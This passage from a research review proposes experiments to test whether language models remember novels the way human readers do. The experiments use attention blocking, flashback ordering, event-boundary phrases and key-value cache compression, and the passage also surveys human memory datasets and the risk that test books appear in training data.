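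| Probes | Can a classifier read this fact here? | about 100,000 tokens, for position in the text | may read the topic, the position or the last place mentioned |
| Averages over passages, one head at a time | Which head stores something that a whole passage shares? | 93,000-token novel and 100,000-token controls | loses facts that affect only a few tokens |
| Autoencoders with slow features | What persists from token to token? | sequences of 256 tokens in training | the autoencoder may supply the persistence itself |
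| Autoencoders trained on averages | What is this long passage about? | about 30,000 tokens | lose the details that distinguish similar passages |
| Attribution that explains attention | Why did this head attend to this token? | prompts of a few sentences | no automatic way to find the important rival tokens |
| Training for sparse attention | Which few connections are enough? | 8,192 tokens, for accuracy only | the new model may work differently from the original |
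| Pruning or blocking attention | Which passages does the answer need? | 20,000 tokens | other passages may compensate, and pruning can cause its own errors |
| Descriptions in words | What does this activation contain? | no established figure | the describing model may guess |

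## What experiments would show whether a model remembers a story as people do?

No experiment has settled this question, but researchers could build better ones from existing methods. They have tried parts of the four proposals below, mostly on short or artificial texts, but apparently nobody has run any of them in full on a novel.

### Desk or piano?

The first proposal tests whether the model keeps a running state of the story. It uses two versions of a novel that differ by one word: in chapter 2, Anna puts a letter in the desk in one version and in the piano in the other. Chapter 3 is about 3,700 tokens long and doesn't mention the letter. The model processes the first three chapters of one version as usual and then receives the question "Where is the letter?" The researcher blocks attention from the question's tokens to everything from Anna's sentence to the end of chapter 2.

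All the text that the question can still attend to has the same wording in both versions. If the answer still depends on the version, the model must have carried the location forward in the vectors it computed for chapter 3, when Anna's sentence was still accessible. Let D be the model's preference for the desk, log p("desk") − log p("piano"). Then

carried share = (D₁ − D₂ with blocking) / (D₁ − D₂ without blocking)

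where D₁ comes from the desk version and D₂ from the piano version. Suppose D₁ is 4 and D₂ is −4 without blocking. If blocking changes them to 1 and −1, the carried share is 25 percent. If both become 0.5, the carried share is zero, and the 0.5 only reflects a general preference for desks as places to keep letters.

The researcher should also block chapter 3's attention to the same stretch of chapter 2:

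| What can attend to Anna's sentence | Answer with a running state | Answer with retrieval on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 3 and the question | correct | correct |
| Chapter 3 only | correct | a guess |
| The question only | less accurate | correct |
| Neither | a guess | a guess |

The last row is a check on the experiment. The two versions give the model identical information, so any remaining difference in the results comes from a mistake, such as another sentence that differs between them.

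The block on attention to Anna's sentence has to cover every token of the question and answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, explains that if only the final token is blocked, information can still reach it through the tokens just before it. The rest of chapter 2 should keep its access to Anna's sentence. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that, in some texts, a model could no longer copy a name if the words around the name had been unable to attend to it.

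Blocking a model's attention to the story removes more than closing the book does for a human reader, who can still search long-term memory and often say where the letter is. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025), removing attention from small networks that recall lists produced errors like those of people with hippocampal amnesia. The errors disappeared when the networks had a larger working memory. A model that fails when its attention is blocked may therefore still resemble an ordinary reader, who also relies on retrieval from memory. Patients with amnesia would be a closer human comparison for the blocked model.

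*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the second and last rows of the table using lists of facts. One list names Mike Mignola as the creator of the comic-book character Abe Sapien and Dark Horse Comics as Mignola's employer, and later replaces Mignola with someone else. The model must say who employed the original creator. Qwen3-32B got 82 percent of such questions right when the researchers hid the original record only from the question, but 45 percent when they hid it from the later text too. The answer usually remained visible elsewhere, so the later tokens had probably preserved the link to it.

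Their test with book text had a different result. Qwen3-32B read simulated events scattered through 32,000 tokens of a book, then answered questions about where objects had been. Hiding most of the characters' earlier movements from the question reduced its correct answers from 40 to 15 out of 100, although the model had processed all the later text with those movements visible. Hiding the same amount of unrelated book text changed the number by at most three. The results may differ because the later facts in the lists concern related people and companies, which leads the model to store the links again, while the surrounding book text has nothing to do with the events.

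### If a later sentence mentions the letter

A real chapter 3 might well return to the letter, and the result would then mean something else:

| What chapter 3 contains | What a carried share above zero would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the letter | The model carries the location forward unprompted |
| "Anna checked that the letter was still where she had left it." | The mention may have made the model retrieve the location and store it again |
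| "Anna took the letter out of the desk, read it and put it back." | Nothing, because the text repeats the answer |

The researcher should run the model on the first two kinds of chapter and compare the results. The researcher should also remove sentences of the third kind and hints such as Anna locking the desk.

*Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (Cai and Cai, 2026) came closest to testing the second kind. In its short artificial histories, one entry records that register S is online, and a later one records only that register M mirrors S. Cai and Cai hid the first entry and asked about M. In 99 pairs of histories, changing the hidden entry changed Qwen3-8B's answer, and the answers matched the hidden entry every time. In a repeat with 256 pairs, the hidden entry affected the answer in 131.

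The wording of the later entry strongly affected whether Qwen3-8B recovered the hidden state. The model did so 94 percent of the time when the entry said that a flag "was made consistent with" a result, but only 52 percent of the time, about chance, when the entry said that the flag "was written from" the result. Probes could read the state from the later entry in both cases. A wrong answer in the letter experiment would therefore not prove that the information is missing, so the researcher should also train probes on chapter 3.

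The model also recovered much less when there were four or eight possible values instead of two. An experiment with only two hiding places, such as a desk and a piano, could therefore overestimate what a model carries forward, so it would be better to use eight. In real long dialogues, Cai and Cai detected no trace of the hidden information in natural later mentions.

The kind of question may also matter. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a rule, such as that a customer can cancel an order only if it is pending, together with the order's status. The models worked out the decision while processing the text and stored it at later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Replacing the stored vectors of the status had almost no effect on the decision in most models, but copying those of just eight later tokens from a text with the opposite decision produced 74 to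 79 percent of the change. This pattern did not hold for questions that only look up a stated fact, as "Where is the letter?" does.

Researchers should therefore add a question about a consequence. Chapter 1 could say that the piano leaves the house on Friday, and the question could be whether the letter will leave too. A model might work this out at Anna's sentence and carry the conclusion forward, even if it doesn't carry forward the letter's location.

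### Telling the writing of the letter last

The second proposal is about story time and uses three versions of a novel of about twenty chapters. The first version tells everything in order. The second moves the chapter in which Ben writes the letter from second to eighteenth and opens it with "Ten years earlier". The third also moves the chapter but leaves out that phrase. The novel has to be long because the time code that Pink and colleagues found is too imprecise to order events within a chapter.

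For each passage, the researcher reads the time code z and fits

z = a · (place in the text) + b · (place in the story) + c

If the code records only text order, b is zero. That is the likely result, since the code also appears in lists of random nouns. The more interesting question is how a model judges story order. The researcher would ask which of two events happened first, and then remove the time code from the attention head that retrieves it. The table shows what should happen when one of the events is in the flashback:

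| How the model judges story order | Accuracy with the code | After removing the code |
|---|---|---|
| It treats text order as story order | below 50% | rises towards 50% |
| It starts from text order and corrects for the flashback | above 50% | falls |
| It uses the events themselves, or a separate code for story time | above 50% | stays about the same |

To find out whether a separate code exists, researchers could look for a direction in the activations that sorts passages by story order. Such a direction might only detect words like "earlier" or "had". To rule this out, researchers should write the flashback in the simple past after its opening phrase, and check that the direction also works on other novels with flashbacks in different places. If the direction still places Ben's chapter early when the opening phrase is removed, it must depend on the events.

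People who watched *Memento* recalled its scenes in an order closer to story order than to viewing order. The existing judgments on *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* cover only text order, so researchers would need to ask the novel's readers about both text order and story order. A model that resembles those readers should make some mistakes that follow story order when asked about text order, and some that follow text order when asked about story order.

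The shuffled novel already covers text order. The closest work on flashbacks is *NEST* (2026), which tested how well seven video models identify relations between events in flashbacks. Five scored zero, and the best had an F1 score of 29 percent. The test measured only the models' answers. Several of the models are from 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

### "A moment later" or "The next morning"

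The third proposal tests whether event boundaries affect retrieval. Anna hides the letter, and a few sentences later she waters the plants. Between the two, one version has the phrase "A moment later" and the other has "The next morning". The phrases are equally long and everything else is identical, so only the second version has a clear event boundary. Readers and models then see both actions and have to say which came first. The measure is

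boundary cost = accuracy with "A moment later" − accuracy with "The next morning"

Event boundaries should make some things harder for people to remember. According to *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), a 2013 study by DuBrow and Davachi found that people remember the order in which things happened better within an event than across a boundary. *Classification of decomposed neural data in memory networks and LLM-based stimuli processing* (Shahzaib, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) summarises research that also links boundaries to worse memory for what comes just before or after them. But boundaries also help people search their memory. When looking for a particular moment in a long sequence, people seem to skip from one boundary to the next.

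If a model groups sentences into events, its accuracy should drop as well. If it relies only on position, its accuracy should be the same for both versions, since they put the same number of tokens between the actions. The test has to be neither too easy nor too hard for a drop to show. Pink and colleagues' models were already close to chance on passages near each other in a novel, so researchers should use short stories and add similar actions until accuracy is around 75 percent.

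Scenes from existing stories would be easier to use, but new scenes also bring new words. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Mistral-7B, attention to distant text mostly depends on exact words. When a question mentioned "the pet", the model's attention did not reach an earlier passage about "the cat". Retrieval could therefore look weaker across a boundary only because the scenes share fewer words. Changing a single phrase avoids this problem.

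Surprise could also explain the worse retrieval, because "The next morning" may be less expected than "A moment later". A third version with an equally unexpected phrase that doesn't start a new event, such as "To her annoyance", would control for this. The researcher could also patch the vectors at "A moment later" into the version with "The next morning". If the event boundary makes retrieval worse, the patch should undo that effect. Existing studies of event boundaries in models mainly compare where the boundaries fall, not how well models retrieve information across them.

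### Retelling a story from part of the cache

The fourth proposal is to reduce a model's memory and see what it no longer recalls. The model processes a story that many people have retold. The researcher then removes or compresses part of the key-value cache and asks for a retelling, shrinking the cache until the model recalls about as many events as the average person. Repeating this many times gives a recall rate for each event, which the researcher can compare with the human rate.

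If shrinking a model's cache makes it lose a story as people do, it should retain the same events that people remember, lose exact wording before the plot, and make details vaguer or more typical. Otherwise, what remains may depend on its position in the text or how much attention it received. Different ways of shrinking the cache could also give different results, so researchers should compare at least random removal, removal of the least attended tokens, and learned compression.

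*KV-Distill* (2025) includes a small version of this experiment without the human comparison. Its learned compression shrank the cache of a Llama 3 model, which then summarised the short story "Galactic Ghost". As the cache got smaller, the summaries contained more invented details and vague statements but kept the general plot. This resembles the way people remember gist, but one story is little evidence, and a model can also produce a plausible plot about a ghost ship from a few remaining fragments.

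To find out how much of a retelling is guesswork, the researcher could take the words whose entries were dropped from the cache and delete them from the story before the model processes it. If the new retellings contain the same errors, the compressed cache held no more information than the remaining words did. If the new retellings are worse, the cache entries for later words had preserved something from the missing passages. The researcher should also have the model retell the story at the same length with its full cache, because a short retelling leaves things out even when the cache is complete.

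Some errors will not come from forgetting. When Zhou and colleagues hid an outdated quantity from two Gemma models, 117 of 120 answers ran on until they reached the length limit, but 103 of those began with the complete correct answer. A test that scores only finished answers would count those 103 as memory failures. Conversely, *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) warns that a model with a compressed cache may still give the right answer when its supporting reasoning has become invalid or incomplete. Retellings are a better test than single questions because they show which parts of the story the model can still connect.

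### Human data that already exist

Four existing datasets could serve as benchmarks, though none has everything that these experiments need:

| Dataset | People | Material | Best use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order judgments, Pink and colleagues | 97 | one novel | story time | judgments of story order |
| Free recall, Raccah and colleagues | 229 | four stories of 948 to 2,389 words | gist, event boundaries | longer stories and later recall |
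| Memory questions, used by Shahzaib and colleagues | 180 | four stories of about 2,050 to 3,500 tokens | gist | unprompted retellings |
| Object locations, Drożdż and Heilbron | 48 | short stories with up to three objects | running state | anything as long as a chapter |

The order judgments are better for comparing readers and models on average than for comparing their individual mistakes. The 97 readers made 990 judgments on 296 pairs of passages, about three per pair, which is too few to tell which pairs people found difficult. Each reader also judged several pairs in a row, while the models saw one pair at a time. Pink and colleagues suggest giving models several pairs in the same context to make the comparison fairer.

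*Pieman* is the best story in the free recall data for studying event boundaries, because 205 other listeners marked its boundaries. Raccah and colleagues tuned their automatic method on those marks and applied it to all four stories, so the boundaries in the other three are less certain. Shahzaib and colleagues had five language models divide their stories into scenes of 45 to 120 seconds, using the memory questions as a guide, so those scenes would be a poor standard for judging whether another language model divides stories as people do.

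The letter experiment would require new data. Researchers could have people read the first three chapters of one version, then ask them where the letter is without letting them look back.

### Books that models saw in training

Famous books are convenient because many people have read them, but they may also be in a model's training data. *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is in the public domain, and the stories in the free recall data come from a popular radio programme and an old children's book. A model could answer questions about any of them from its training. Removing questions that it can answer without the text helps, but the text might still trigger partial memories that help it answer the rest.

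A model's memory of the published book would matter more in some experiments than in others. The desk and piano versions largely control for it. Such a memory could push the answers towards the original location in both versions, but it couldn't make them change when the researcher changes the location. Pink and colleagues' shuffled novel controls for it in judgments of text order, but shuffling would destroy the plot that the story-time and gist experiments need.

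The gist experiment is the most vulnerable to memorization, since a model that has lost most of its cache could fill the gaps with what it learned about the book in training. Changing the names isn't enough, because the model may still recognize the plot. Researchers could instead change several events and check whether the model's retelling reverts to the published version. People who already know the book might make the same mistake, so researchers should test them separately from new readers.

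The safest material is a new novel that neither the participants nor the model have seen. A book published after the model's training ended would also do. Drożdż and Heilbron generated new stories from templates, which works for a paragraph but would make a novel very repetitive. They also used Pythia and OLMo 2, whose training data are public, so researchers can check whether a book is in the data. Models with public training data and long context windows would allow the same check in experiments on a whole novel.
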